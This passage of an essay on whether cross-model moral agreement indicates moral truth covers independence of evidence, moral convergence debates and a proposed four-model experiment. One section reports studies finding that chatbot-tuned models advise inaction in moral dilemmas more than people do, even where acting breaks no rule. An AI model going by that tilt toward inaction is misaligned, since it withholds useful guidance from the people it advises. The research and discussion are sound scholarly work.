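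When models agree on a moral question that people disagree about, the easy-question explanation has to include a reason why the question is easier for models, since it evidently isn't easy for people in general. One reason may be that people often have a stake in the answer. Slaveholders had strong reasons not to see that slavery was wrong, and a judge with nothing to lose might have found the question simple. But two models could also agree about slavery because most of the text they learned from condemns it.

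A gap in that text could make every model fail on the same cases. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish failures due to chance in the training process from failures due to the data. Training again on the same data can help with the first kind but not much with the second. If a group makes up 1 percent of a population, a training set of 100 randomly chosen members has a 37 percent chance of including nobody from the group. Five models trained on a set that left the group out would all lack evidence about it. If each model had its own random set, the chance that all five sets left the group out would be 0.7 percent.

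For moral questions, the missing group might be people who were harmed by a practice and left no writing about it. Independent random samples of the whole population would probably include some of them, but more books by people who benefited from the practice would not add the missing group's views, even if many models were trained on those books.

### Human populations share sources too

Rater pools have the same problem as models. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in 350 cultures as evidence of a general course of social evolution. The statistician Francis Galton objected that cultures can resemble each other because they borrowed a custom or inherited it from common ancestors, so the 350 weren't separate pieces of evidence. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem.

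Geographic proximity can make unrelated things look connected. *Neighbours and relatives* gives the example of Nobel prizes and IKEA stores. Both are common in northern Europe, so they are correlated across countries even though neither causes the other. Neighboring countries are often also related by descent, which makes it hard to separate the effects of proximity and descent.

Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, measured how much contact and shared ancestry matter for countries' values. They used the distances between countries and the family relationships between their languages as signs of each. In World Values Survey data on the two dimensions of the Inglehart–Welzel map, shared ancestry accounted for roughly half of the differences between countries in traditional versus secular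 values, and about 80 percent in survival versus self-expression values.

Few researchers correct for similarities among countries in the same region. Among 50 highly cited articles comparing values between countries, only 8 percent included any such correction. In simulations where two characteristics of countries had no causal connection but both varied strongly by region, the usual statistical test falsely found a connection up to 77 percent of the time, when the rate should be only 5 percent. Common remedies, such as controlling for latitude, often left the false positive rate above 50 percent.

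If Swedes, Norwegians and Danes all call an act justifiable, their agreement is worth much less than three independent judgments. If their moral errors correlated at 0.8, the three populations would count as about 1.2 independent ones. Populations that live far apart may not be independent either, because English, French, Spanish and Portuguese colonists took their institutions and norms to other continents. The 60 societies in Curry and colleagues' study are better evidence than 60 modern countries would be, because that sample was designed to limit common ancestry, though even such samples can't remove it completely.

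Looking at cases where populations disagree avoids part of the problem of shared sources. If most Australians accept divorce and most Pakistanis reject it, neither majority is repeating the other's verdict. But the problem returns when researchers compare many pairs of populations. A study that paired Sweden with Jordan, Norway with Egypt and Denmark with Iraq would mostly test the same contrast between two groups of related cultures three times. If models trained on these populations agreed in all three pairs, that would be much less informative than agreement in three pairs that were unrelated to one another.

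When people in one country borrow a moral view from another, their agreement still carries some evidence of its own if they adopted the view only after hearing the arguments and trying to refute them. It carries much less if a conqueror imposed the view. The survey answers may be identical in both cases, so a researcher would have to know the history to decide how much weight to give them.

### What kind of independence is needed?

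Scientists also argue from agreement between different methods, and philosophers call these robustness arguments. The best-known example concerns Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. In the early 20th century, the physicist Jean Perrin pointed out that thirteen different ways of measuring it gave about the same result, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if molecules didn't exist. If very different judges agreed in their moral verdicts, a moral realist might hope to argue the same way.

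Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, distinguish two meanings of independence in such arguments. Methods have ontic independence if they use different materials, assumptions or theories. They have conditional probabilistic independence if, once we know whether the hypothesis is true, one method's result doesn't help us predict another's. We can multiply likelihood ratios, as in the calculation that gave 69 to 1 for five pools, only with the second kind.

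Stegenga and Menon show that even two results from entirely separate methods can each support a hypothesis but support it less together. Suppose the hypothesis is that exactly one of two suspects was at a crime scene. A fingerprint from one suspect supports it, and so does a phone record placing the other suspect there, but together they refute it.

More often, the methods turn out to share something. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists reported a new structure inside bacteria and named it the mesosome. They saw it with both electron and light microscopes, after preparing the samples in several ways, and other researchers spent years trying to work out what it did. A biologist in 1965 had good reason to think the structure was real because several methods showed it, but most scientists now think that preparing the samples created it.

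However, Stegenga and Menon argue that a shared assumption is harmless if it is almost certainly true. Two microscopes can both depend on the theory of optics without making their agreement weaker evidence, because nobody seriously doubts that theory. Similarly, it does no harm if two models learned from the same textbooks that burns hurt and that arsenic is poisonous. Shared moral opinions in their training text are a problem, because the test is supposed to check those opinions.

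Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), doubts that scientists look for probabilistic independence. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw grains from pollen jiggling in water. He tried pollen from other plants, then powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and the particles still moved. These experiments were far from independent, since they used the same liquid and much the same equipment, so a fault in one would have made faults in the others more likely. Yet the later experiments were valuable because they ruled out the possibility that the movement came from something peculiar to one plant or to living matter.

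On Schupbach's account, a new method adds evidence when it can rule out an explanation that fitted all the earlier results. By this standard, an eleventh Chinese model that agrees with ten others adds little, because any explanation that fitted the first ten will usually fit the eleventh. If one copy of a model is trained on Swedish ratings and another on Jordanian ratings, agreement between them makes it less likely that the raters determined the verdict, but both copies still have the same pretraining. Agreement between a model trained only on old Chinese books and one trained only on old English books would also count against shared text as the explanation. But people wrote both sets of books, so even this comparison couldn't rule out a moral bias that nearly all people share.

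## Does moral agreement between cultures point to truth or to a shared bias?

People who learned their morals independently may still agree because they are all human. Their shared nature might help them recognize what is right, or it might give them all the same prejudice. Philosophers debated this long before language models existed, though they usually started from disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) cites the ancient philosopher Sextus Empiricus, who observed that one person thinks bad what another thinks good and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. Some moral realists have reversed the argument and treat growing agreement as a sign that people are discovering moral facts.

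### The case for truth

Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that moral agreement can be evidence of moral truth. People once disagreed deeply about slavery, workers' rights and women's rights, and moral argument helped to settle those disputes. According to *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* (Hassan, 2019), Smith thought the best explanation was that people were converging on "extremely unobvious a priori moral truths", which they could reach by reasoning alone. He expected most of today's disputes to end in agreement too, if people were fully rational and informed. Realists often compare this with physics, where scientists disagree about a hypothesis at first and later agree because there is a fact to find.

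Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, gave more detailed historical evidence of a shift toward liberalism, by which he means treating people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing needless violence and coercion. Aristotle saw nothing wrong with waging war to capture slaves, but every country has now outlawed slavery. No country was a real democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Governments also gave up judicial torture, and women won the vote.

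Huemer thinks that if moral facts exist and people have some ability to find them, moral beliefs should start out varied and slowly converge, as beliefs about the Earth's origin did. In one ancient Egyptian account, the Earth was the child of Sky and Moisture, while the Iroquois believed that a muskrat had made the land by piling mud on a turtle's back. Astronomers in Egypt, Japan and Venezuela now agree on how the Earth formed.

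He then argues that the usual alternatives can't explain the trend. Genes change too slowly to explain why the United States ended legal segregation in the 1960s, and there is no reason to think racists had started having fewer children. Culture can change fast enough, but that doesn't explain why so many cultures moved in the same direction on so many issues. Industrialization might have made slavery unprofitable, for example, but it doesn't obviously explain why women gained the vote. Liberal values also don't look like a typical bias, since they require people to respect outsiders whom both genes and custom would lead them to despise.

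The trend toward agreement is much clearer for slavery than for the questions in the World Values Survey. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries grew further apart on most of those questions over four decades. Huemer can reply that convergence takes centuries, so four decades is a short time. But an invariance test needs questions on which majorities in different cultures still disagree, and views on those questions haven't converged yet.

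### Explanations that need no moral facts

Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, accepts most of Huemer's history and explains it by self-interest, prosperity and empathy. He starts with nomadic hunter-gatherers, who share meat and don't let any man give orders to another. They do this, he argues, to protect themselves from bullies. Farming later supported large populations and armies, and hierarchical societies destroyed or absorbed their egalitarian neighbors. Most people in a hierarchy still disliked being abused, so they pushed for better treatment whenever they had the power.

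Several forces then spread liberal treatment to more people. Groups that won rights inspired others to demand the same. Richer societies had better policing and less reason for violence, and people who rarely saw violence became more sensitive to it. Contact between groups also made empathy easier. On this account, these changes could have happened without anyone recognizing a moral fact.

Cofnas thinks self-interest explains the history of moral reform better than moral discovery does. The American colonists declared that all men are created equal but kept their slaves. He asks why they didn't apply equality to everyone if they had discovered a truth about it. A realist can answer that people often grasp a principle but ignore the applications that would cost them money. Self-interest also can't explain the growing concern for animals, which can't demand better treatment, so Cofnas has to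 appeal to empathy there.

Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, questions whether so many changes in the same direction are a coincidence, because they weren't independent. Opponents of slavery influenced opponents of racism, campaigners for racial and sexual equality both appealed to rights, and the Indian independence movement inspired many others. Countries negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together at the United Nations, after a world war that most of them had experienced. This is Galton's problem again, since a hundred countries that abolished slavery under one another's influence count as far fewer than a hundred separate discoveries.

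Hopster also points to common causes such as industrialization and wealth. Many people had recognized that slavery was morally questionable long before abolition. According to historical work by Nigel Pleasants that Hopster cites, abolitionist campaigns succeeded only after wage labor offered a competitive alternative. If recognizing the wrong had been the main cause, we might have expected abolition much earlier.

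Huemer also raises a challenge about reasoning. Suppose people believe they should respect the interests of their own tribe, and come to respect outsiders because they see no morally relevant difference between the two. Huemer asks where that insight came from, if not from a moral intuition. Hopster answers that people want to treat like cases alike, and that this desire can change their views whether or not there are moral facts. He concedes that it doesn't determine the direction of change. Someone who notices the inconsistency could instead decide to care less about the tribe.

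Hopster concludes that antirealism, which here means denying that we know any mind-independent moral truths, explains the history better because it also accounts for reversals such as Nazi racism. But a theory that fits progress and regress equally well gains little support from either. He also predicts, more specifically, that a society's values will shift when previously excluded people join its moral discussions. Realists would probably predict the same, because those people know things about the harm done to them that others don't.

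#### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Hassan asks what caused people to agree. An argument may change someone's mind without being a good one, because a speaker can win through rhetoric or good looks. In one experiment Hassan cites, young Chinese men accepted unfair offers more often when an attractive woman made them. People also conform to the views of a group. In a 1936 experiment by Muzafer Sherif, participants watched a spot of light in a dark room and described how it moved. Their reports differed widely at first but grew alike once they had to give them in front of the group.

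Many people changed their moral views without any argument. Non-Muslims under early Islamic rule could avoid a special tax by converting, and Scandinavian nobles had political and economic reasons to adopt Christianity. People may also value agreement for its own sake, as a football team needs matching shirts, whatever the color. Hassan concludes that moral realists need historical evidence that moral argument produced the convergence and that people accepted it for good reasons.

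His argument draws on a distinction made by the philosopher Bernard Williams, who accepted that humanity might one day agree about ethics but doubted that the facts would have guided people to that agreement. Scientists who disagree usually accept the same methods for settling the question, while people who disagree about euthanasia have no comparable agreement about what would settle it.

Huemer replies to antirealists that if disagreement would be evidence against realism, agreement must be evidence for it. Hassan rejects this symmetry, but Huemer is right as a matter of probability, though agreement may support realism only very slightly. Suppose societies would have a 95 percent chance of converging if there were moral facts to discover, and a 90 percent chance if there weren't, because trade and self-interest would lead them to agree anyway. Convergence would then favor moral facts by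 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06 to 1, and lasting disagreement would count against them by 0.10/0.05, or 2 to 1. If Cofnas is right that both views predict convergence equally well, it supports neither.

### What if moral truth is a kind of self-interest?

Cofnas assumes that people who pursue their own interests aren't tracking moral truth. Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, argues that this depends on what moral truth is. He agrees that Cofnas has answered Huemer if moral facts are independent of what people want. But some philosophers, following Thomas Hobbes, think moral facts are facts about how people can best achieve their own goals in the long run, including goals that come from sympathy for others. On that view, slaves who fought for freedom because they would be better off free were responding to the kind of fact that makes slavery wrong.

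Arvan extends this to the oppressors, arguing that their victims tend to revolt or find allies, so cruelty comes to harm the oppressors themselves over time. This kind of realism would then predict convergence on liberalism, and the details of how it happened could support or undermine particular versions of the theory.

The usual objection is that such facts are only about prudence. A tyrant who knew he would die rich and unchallenged would still seem to be doing wrong, even if tyranny served all his goals. Arvan replies that nearly everyone accepts that it is rational to take the means to one's goals, while many doubt that separate moral facts exist, so revising our idea of morality may be worth it. His view also makes the protection of animals and future people depend on how much others happen to care about them, since neither can revolt.

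The dispute matters to the question of shared bias because Cofnas and Arvan can accept the same history and still disagree about whether liberal beliefs track the truth. More historical evidence can't settle that part of their disagreement.

### Too much agreement?

Hanno Sauer argues in *The Argument from Agreement* (2019) that the existing moral agreement counts against mind-independent moral facts. If there were such facts, he reasons, we should expect a lot of moral disagreement. We don't find much, so he concludes that moral realism is false.

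He expects disagreement by analogy with science. Untrained people get physics wrong, and they find natural selection and the workings of prices hard to accept. If moral facts were also independent of human minds, untrained people should presumably find them strange too, and different societies should make different mistakes. Agreement without training would suggest that moral beliefs come from something people already share, such as their psychology. In the 60-society study, people almost always approved of the same seven kinds of cooperation, which is the sort of evidence that would support his claim that disagreement is limited.

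A philosophy blog post with the same title, *The Argument from Agreement* (2020), replies that moral realism by itself predicts neither agreement nor disagreement. Realism holds only that moral facts don't depend on what we think. Predicting either one requires a further assumption about how hard those facts are to find. The post also disputes Sauer's picture of science, because many scientific truths are intuitive, such as the fact that a mug won't fall through a desk, which people know without training.

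Invented numbers can illustrate the reply. Suppose that if there are no mind-independent moral facts, people's similar needs still give near-universal agreement a 60 percent chance. If such facts exist and are as obvious as the mug, the chance might be 90 percent, and agreement would favor realism by 1.5 to 1. If they exist but are as hard to grasp as relativity, the chance might be 20 percent, and agreement would count against realism by 3 to 1. Sauer's argument is therefore only as strong as the case that moral facts would be hard to grasp.

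Huemer is explaining agreement that people reached after long disagreement, while Sauer is explaining how little people disagree in the first place. Agreement on something that once seemed absurd is harder to attribute to shared instinct. The abolition of slavery is therefore stronger evidence of moral truth than the universal belief that people should help their families, unless Hopster and Hassan's other explanations account for abolition.

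### What distant judges can do

People can learn from outsiders without deciding whether moral facts exist. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist Amartya Sen distinguishes closed impartiality, which considers only the views of people inside a society, from open impartiality, which also includes the views of people outside it. A group can be perfectly fair to its own members and still share a prejudice that none of them notices.

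Sen takes the idea from Adam Smith, who asked how our conduct would look to an impartial spectator. One of Smith's examples was infanticide in ancient Greece, which even Plato and Aristotle accepted. An Athenian who consulted every other Athenian fairly might never have heard an objection. Someone from a society that raised all its infants could have objected and shown that a society could manage without the practice. According to *Distant voices* (Fraser 2014), Sen uses the spectator to bring faraway views into our deliberations and protect us from parochialism.

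Sen treats an outsider's objection as a reason to re-examine a custom, not as proof of moral truth, since the outsider may be wrong. Consulting outsiders also can't reveal a prejudice they share with the people asking. If every society the Athenians knew had practiced infanticide, consulting them would only have made the Athenians more confident that it was acceptable.

Fraser thinks Sen wavers on whether values belong to all humans or to particular cultures, and an outsider's criticism has less force if they are only cultural. Others object that an imagined spectator is a product of upbringing and will tend to repeat local conventions, which is a reason to consult real outsiders. Sen mainly criticized John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality* (2025) argues that Rawls's theory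 has plenty of room for outside views.

On Sen's approach, disagreement between copies of a model trained on different populations is more useful than agreement. If a copy trained on Swedish ratings condemns a practice that a copy trained on Jordanian ratings accepts, both publics have a reason to reexamine the practice. Agreement between the copies would not reveal an error that both publics might share.

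### Errors that everyone might share

Several moral attitudes are common enough to appear in almost any set of rater pools. Some philosophers think these attitudes are mistaken, but that is usually as disputed as the morality of divorce.

#### Causing harm and letting it happen

People tend to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act, a pattern called omission bias. In *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, participants judged eleven of twelve offenses to be less wrong when committed by omission than by action. On average, they gave 15 months in prison for euthanasia by action and 10 months for euthanasia by omission.

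However, omission bias may not be universal. *Small-scale utilitarianism* tested for it among 120 Mayangna and Miskito villagers in Nicaragua. In one story, a truck is about to hit five people, and a man can save them by calling someone into its path. In another version, the person is already walking into the truck's path, and the man doesn't warn him. The villagers rated calling the person at 3.58 on a five-point scale and staying silent at 3.51. With stampeding cattle instead of a truck, the ratings were 3.68 and 3.53. Neither difference was distinguishable from chance, and both went in the opposite direction from omission bias. About 60 people rated each story, so the study could easily have missed a small bias.

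An earlier study of a Maya community in Mexico didn't find the bias either, though its participants judged the act and the omission about equally bad, while the Nicaraguan villagers judged them about equally good. One possible reason for the missing bias is that people in close-knit communities imagine the characters as having ties to each other. Other research found that participants who distinguished acts from omissions among strangers stopped doing so when the people involved were friends.

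If these results hold up, every rater pool in a study may share omission bias even though not everyone has it. Pools recruited online in 20 industrialized countries could all have it, and a researcher would see nothing unusual.

It takes a moral argument to show that judging harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful omissions is an error. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* treats it as an error, using the example of parents who hesitate to vaccinate a child although the disease is much more dangerous than the vaccine. The example is persuasive because the same child bears both risks, so refusing the vaccine protects nobody. But a man who calls a stranger in front of a truck kills one person to help others. Many philosophers think this difference matters, because people have a right not to be used that way. A consequentialist, who judges acts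 only by their results, will say that the person who stays silent is just as much to blame.

#### One's own group

Almost every society approves of helping family and one's own group. Cofnas adds that hunter-gatherers who treated each other as equals were often brutal to their neighbors. He cites a survey of 20th-century research on foraging and small-scale societies, in which war caused between 8.3 and 59 percent of male deaths. He argues that even now, no society has a mainstream movement to treat outsiders as genuine equals. As an example, he cites a 2017 survey in which 57 percent of likely American voters said the government spent too much on foreign aid and 6 percent said too little.

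The foreign aid figures are weak evidence of bias. Someone can care about foreigners but doubt that aid helps them, or overestimate how much the government spends on it. The evidence from war is stronger, but it mainly concerns how people treated enemies.

Huemer thinks both cultural and evolutionary pressures explain why people favor their own group. He lists the belief that one's own children are more important than other people among the apparent biases. But that belief can mean two things. A mother may think her child matters more than other children from everyone's point of view, which is hard to defend, since every other mother could think the same. Or she may think she owes her own child more than she owes a stranger's. Many moral theories accept this, and most people would think worse of a mother who didn't. A rater who answers that a mother should save her own child could hold either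 belief.

#### Animals and future people

Across cultures, respondents to the Moral Machine preferred to spare humans over pets. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* covers 52 models and finds that commercial models, and open ones with more than 10 billion parameters, generally also put humans before animals.

This agreement doesn't show that people or models undervalue animals, because many people who campaign for animals would also save the human. It is harder to say how much animal suffering a small human benefit can justify. Someone who thinks that equal pain matters equally, whoever feels it, will regard most current farming as a terrible shared error. Others hold that human lives have a higher moral status, or that morality is an arrangement between beings who can make and keep agreements. On either view, people may give animals less weight, though not necessarily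 ignore their pain.

Future people are a similar case, except that they can't be surveyed. Every rater pool consists of people alive now, who would have to make the sacrifices needed to protect their descendants. If raters discounted harm by 3 percent a year, a death 100 years from now would count about one-nineteenth as much as a death today, and a death 500 years from now would count less than one two-millionth as much. Many philosophers think the date of a death can't matter that much. But there are better reasons for giving distant harms less weight, such as uncertainty about whether our choices will affect them. Some philosophers also doubt that we can wrong people who would never have existed if we had acted differently.

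Adding more countries to the comparison wouldn't correct any bias against animals or future people. Both would be missing from every country's rater pool, so their interests would count only as far as the raters considered them.

### Language models prefer inaction

Models can amplify a human tendency. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 people from a representative American sample. The study used 13 moral dilemmas, including whether to allow assisted suicide, and nine conflicts between self-interest and the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. The models were more altruistic than people in the conflicts, but in the dilemmas they recommended inaction more often.

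Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that the models preferred inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule. This makes the preference harder to defend. A person who thinks that killing is worse than letting die has a reason not to act when acting means killing someone, but that reason doesn't apply when acting breaks no rule and would help more people. Caution might still be sensible for a chatbot that has heard only one side of a story.

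The bias appeared again in a study with 474 new participants and reworded dilemmas, and in another that used everyday conflicts from Reddit. In the Reddit conflicts, the models strongly favored inaction and the human participants didn't.

Cheung and colleagues then looked for the cause by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed a strong bias toward inaction. The version that had only been pretrained didn't show this bias, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The bias therefore seems to come from the chatbot fine-tuning, and not directly from the human text used in pretraining. The comparison covered only one family of models, so other chatbots may have acquired the bias differently.

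If chatbot training often has this effect, a copy of a model trained on American ratings and another trained on Nicaraguan ratings could both advise a man not to act, even though the villagers judged acting and staying silent about the same. Maier told Dolan that collecting people's opinions of a model's answers isn't enough to detect biases like this. Each answer can seem reasonable to a rater who sees it alone.

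Not everyone would remove such a bias. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that mental shortcuts often serve people well, so developers make an ethical choice when they decide which ones a model should keep.

### Telling shared bias from shared insight

If nobody can start from a list of correct moral verdicts, people need other evidence to show that a shared attitude is a bias. That evidence could be what caused the attitude, whether it conflicts with people's other judgments, or whether it changes when they think harder.

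#### A cause unrelated to truth

Cofnas uses a standard form of argument that Guy Kahane set out. If a process that doesn't track the truth explains why a person holds a belief, the person isn't justified in holding it. For example, if natural selection favored parents who cared more for their own children, people would believe in special duties to their children whether or not such duties existed. Their agreement would then be no evidence for or against those duties.

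But this argument can undermine almost any moral belief. Huemer uses evolution to discredit favoritism toward one's own group, and treats the belief in equality as a product of reason. Cofnas answers that belief in equality rests partly on empathy, which evolved because it helped animals look after relatives and cooperate with partners. If having an evolved cause discredits favoritism, it should discredit empathy too. A realist can reply that empathy helps us notice suffering and that suffering really is bad, but that reply assumes a moral truth.

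Arvan's disagreement with Cofnas about self-interest is another example. We can't decide whether a process tracks moral truth without some view of what moral truth is.

On any serious view, whether an act is right doesn't depend on whether the question calls for "yes" or "no", or on how attractive the person defending the act is. If a verdict depends on such things, we can call that a bias without taking sides in moral philosophy. We can say this of the models' habit of answering "no", but not of favoring one's family, because some theories treat the family relationship as morally relevant.

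#### Conflict with other judgments

An attitude may also clash with something the same people believe more firmly. Hopster borrows Victor Kumar's example of a dog owner who eats meat but finds dog fighting abhorrent. A vegetarian friend asks how dog fighting differs from factory farming. Unless the dog owner can find a morally relevant difference, one of the two judgments has to change.

The vegetarian only needs to compare judgments that the dog owner already holds, without assuming that factory farming is wrong. This approach therefore depends less on a moral theory than looking for causes does. It can also expose an error that every population shares, as long as the error conflicts with each population's other beliefs. Suppose people everywhere think it is wrong to cause an animal severe pain for entertainment, but accept the same pain for slightly cheaper food. They would have a reason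 to reconsider even if no society disagreed with them.

But a conflict between judgments doesn't show which one is wrong, and a completely consistent set of beliefs can still be wrong. The dog owner could restore consistency by deciding that dog fighting is acceptable. Most people would give up the judgment they hold less firmly, but a firm judgment may itself be a prejudice. A slaveholder who noticed that he believed both in human equality and in slavery might have given up equality. People are also good at finding differences between cases to defend their habits, and deciding whether a difference is relevant takes moral judgment.

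#### Change after reflection

The remaining test is whether an attitude survives when people learn the facts and consider objections. Hassan quotes the philosopher David Brink's claim that when people changed their views of practices like slavery through informed reflection, they nearly always moved from approval to disapproval. If people in many cultures started with opposite views and moved toward the same one after thinking carefully, shared prejudice would be a less convincing explanation for their agreement.

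Hassan's examples show why this is hard to establish. Sherif's participants also changed their reports after hearing from others, but they learned nothing about the light. A change of mind is better evidence if people considered strong arguments on both sides, answered privately and had nothing to gain from agreeing. The evidence is stronger still if they can explain what persuaded them and still hold the new view months later.

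Reflection also leaves many disputes unresolved. Moral philosophers have thought about acts and omissions for longer than almost any rater will, and they still disagree about whether omission bias is an error, as consequentialists hold, or an insight. People's reflection starts from what they already feel and know, so they may never question a prejudice that seems obviously true to everyone.

How much the possibility of a shared bias matters depends on what moral truth is. If moral truth is what people would endorse after ideal reflection, an attitude that survived such reflection everywhere wouldn't be a bias. A moral realist can take the attitude's survival as evidence that it is correct, but has to accept that an error could be so natural to human beings that no amount of reflection would reveal it to them.

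## How could the test be run so that its result means something?

No experiment on language models can rule out an error that every human makes. But a better experiment could separate the effects of raters from those of training text, which existing comparisons either mix together or vary one at a time. Researchers have used methods similar to each part of the design proposed below, but nobody has combined them.

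Researchers would pretrain one model on text A and another on text B, two bodies of writing with as little in common as possible. They would then fine-tune one copy of each model on ratings from pool X and another copy on ratings from pool Y, producing four models: AX, AY, BX and BY. All four are necessary. With only AX and BY, a contradiction could come from the text or the raters, as it could between an American company's model and a Chinese one.

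### Choosing the cases first

Before training anything, the researchers would survey both populations on a long list of cases that each state the place and the relevant facts. Cases with opposite majorities become the disagreement cases. Some will qualify only by chance, especially where opinion is almost evenly split, so a second sample of people should confirm them. The researchers should then publish the list so they can't drop awkward cases after seeing the models' answers.

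The raters would judge cases that aren't in the test but cover the same subjects, so their ratings could change the models' verdicts without supplying the test answers. They should always choose between answers on opposite sides. People should write those answers, because a chatbot's answers would carry the influence of its own training text into all four models.

The list also needs cases on which both populations agree, to measure how reliably each model gives a sensible verdict. To detect models that give the same answer whatever the case, it needs pairs of cases that differ in one morally relevant feature. For example, all four models should judge a doctor more harshly for revealing a patient's secret to amuse friends than for revealing it to prevent a murder.

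### Reading the agreement rates

The invented figures below show how often two of the models would agree on the disagreement cases. They assume that each model follows whatever determines its verdicts 90 percent of the time, and that the two texts favor opposite verdicts in half of these cases.

| What determines the verdicts | Same text, different raters | Different text, same raters | Different text and raters |
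|---|---|---|---|
| The raters | 18% | 82% | 18% |
| The text | 82% | 50% | 50% |
| The raters in half the cases, the text in the rest | 50% | 66% | 34% |
| Something common to all four models | 82% | 82% | 82% |

AX and AY learned from the same text but had different raters, so they will often contradict each other if the raters matter. The same goes for AX and BX if the text matters, since they had the same raters but learned from different texts. The most informative comparisons are AX with BY and AY with BX, because those pairs share neither text nor raters. High agreement there would count against the idea that the models mirror their raters or copy one text. It would fit the idea that they track moral truth, but it would also fit their having learned a moral habit common to the writers of both texts.

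When all four models agree on a disagreement case, their verdict matches one population's majority. If it is always the same population, one general tendency, such as permissiveness, could explain every agreement. That explanation is less convincing if the models' shared verdicts match X's majority on some subjects and Y's on others.

The researchers should also train a second copy of each model from a different random starting point. If two copies of AX agree only 75 percent of the time, nobody should expect AX and BY to agree more often. The researchers also need a baseline, such as how often two models' verdicts match when the verdicts are on different cases.

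### How many cases?

To estimate an agreement rate p within a margin d at 95 percent confidence, a researcher needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

cases. The number is largest when p is 0.5, and for a margin of five points it is then 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 384. A rate of 82 percent would need only 227, but nobody knows the rate beforehand. If the populations have opposite majorities on a fifth of the candidates, the researchers must start with about 1,900 candidates to find 384 disagreement cases.

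These calculations treat the cases as independent. Suppose instead that they come in groups of ten on the same subject, and that agreement is correlated at 0.2 within each group. The required number then grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, to about 1,075 disagreement cases and 5,400 candidates. It is therefore better to spread the cases over many subjects, with a few on each.

Even the smaller survey would need 384,000 answers to ask 100 people in each of the two populations about each of 1,920 candidates. If each person answers 50 questions, that takes 7,680 people. Yakura and colleagues paid British and American participants £3.80 for a session that typically lasted 22 minutes. At that rate, the survey would cost about £29,000, not counting the second sample.

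### Cost and capability

Pretraining needn't cost much more. Liu trained three models with 294 million parameters on different collections of old Chinese text, using the same design and procedure for each. Each took about four hours on a single H100, a processor widely used for AI. Liu's model with 983 million parameters took 21 hours. Computation grows roughly in proportion to parameters times tokens, so a model the size of talkie, trained once through 260 billion tokens, would take about 12,000 hours on the same processor. At $3 an hour, each model would cost about $37,000. The design needs two pretrained models, or four with the second copies, and fine-tuning them adds little to the cost.

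Small models are cheap to run but probably not good enough, because a weak model moves every figure in the table toward 50 percent and makes the explanations harder to tell apart. The researchers should set a pass mark on the uncontroversial cases in advance and draw no conclusion from models that miss it. Talkie might pass if the questions are short. Yakura and colleagues built their experiment around unfinished sentences partly because talkie is worse than leading models at staying coherent in long conversations.

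Finding enough separate text is harder than finding the money. Liu's training collection contains 1.24 billion tokens, about 1/200 of talkie's. Modern Chinese and English web text is plentiful, but people translate and quote so much of it that the two collections would share many sources.

The easiest first test would use talkie and its web-trained twin, since both already exist and researchers would only have to fine-tune them on two rater pools. People who write on the web have inherited many ideas from books published before 1930, so agreement between these models would be weaker evidence than agreement between models trained on old English and old Chinese. But the test could show whether the training text or the choice of raters affects the verdicts more.

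### Keeping only what holds everywhere

Statisticians already use agreement across conditions as evidence in problems where they can check the answer. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) is based on the idea that an outcome's direct causes predict it in the same way wherever the data come from. Suppose rain raises a river and a high river makes people buy sandbags. Both rain and sandbag sales predict the river's height. If one town starts giving sandbags away, sales there no longer predict the river's height as they did before, but rain still does.

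Their method tries every combination of possible predictors. It keeps a combination if

outcome = weighted sum of the predictors + noise

fits the data from every environment with the same weights and the same distribution of noise. An environment is a set of conditions under which somebody collected data, such as one town. The method then reports only the predictors that appear in all the surviving combinations. If the environments are identical, every combination may survive, and the method reports nothing.

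Peters and colleagues tested this on yeast, using 160 normal samples and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. The method made eight checkable predictions about which gene affects which, and six were right. Random guesses would be right 9.2 percent of the time, and no competing method got more than two of eight right. With a looser check on how well the model fitted the data, the method made 21 predictions, and nine were right.

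Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, extended the idea to data such as photographs, where nobody can list the useful features beforehand. A program that learns from photographs of cows in pastures and camels in deserts may classify by the color of the ground. If 80 percent of the cows in one collection stand on grass and 90 percent in another, the link between cows and grass varies, and the program should ignore it. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a way Φ of turning inputs into features, and a classifier w that uses those features, to

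minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), where w must be the best classifier for Φ in every environment e.

Rₑ is the error in environment e. In one experiment, a program had to tell low digits from high ones in colored images. The color matched the label 80 percent of the time in one training environment, 90 percent in the other and 10 percent in the final test. With ordinary training, the program relied on color and scored 17.1 percent on the test. With IRM, it scored 66.9 percent. The best possible score was 75 percent, because the researchers had deliberately mislabeled a quarter of the images.

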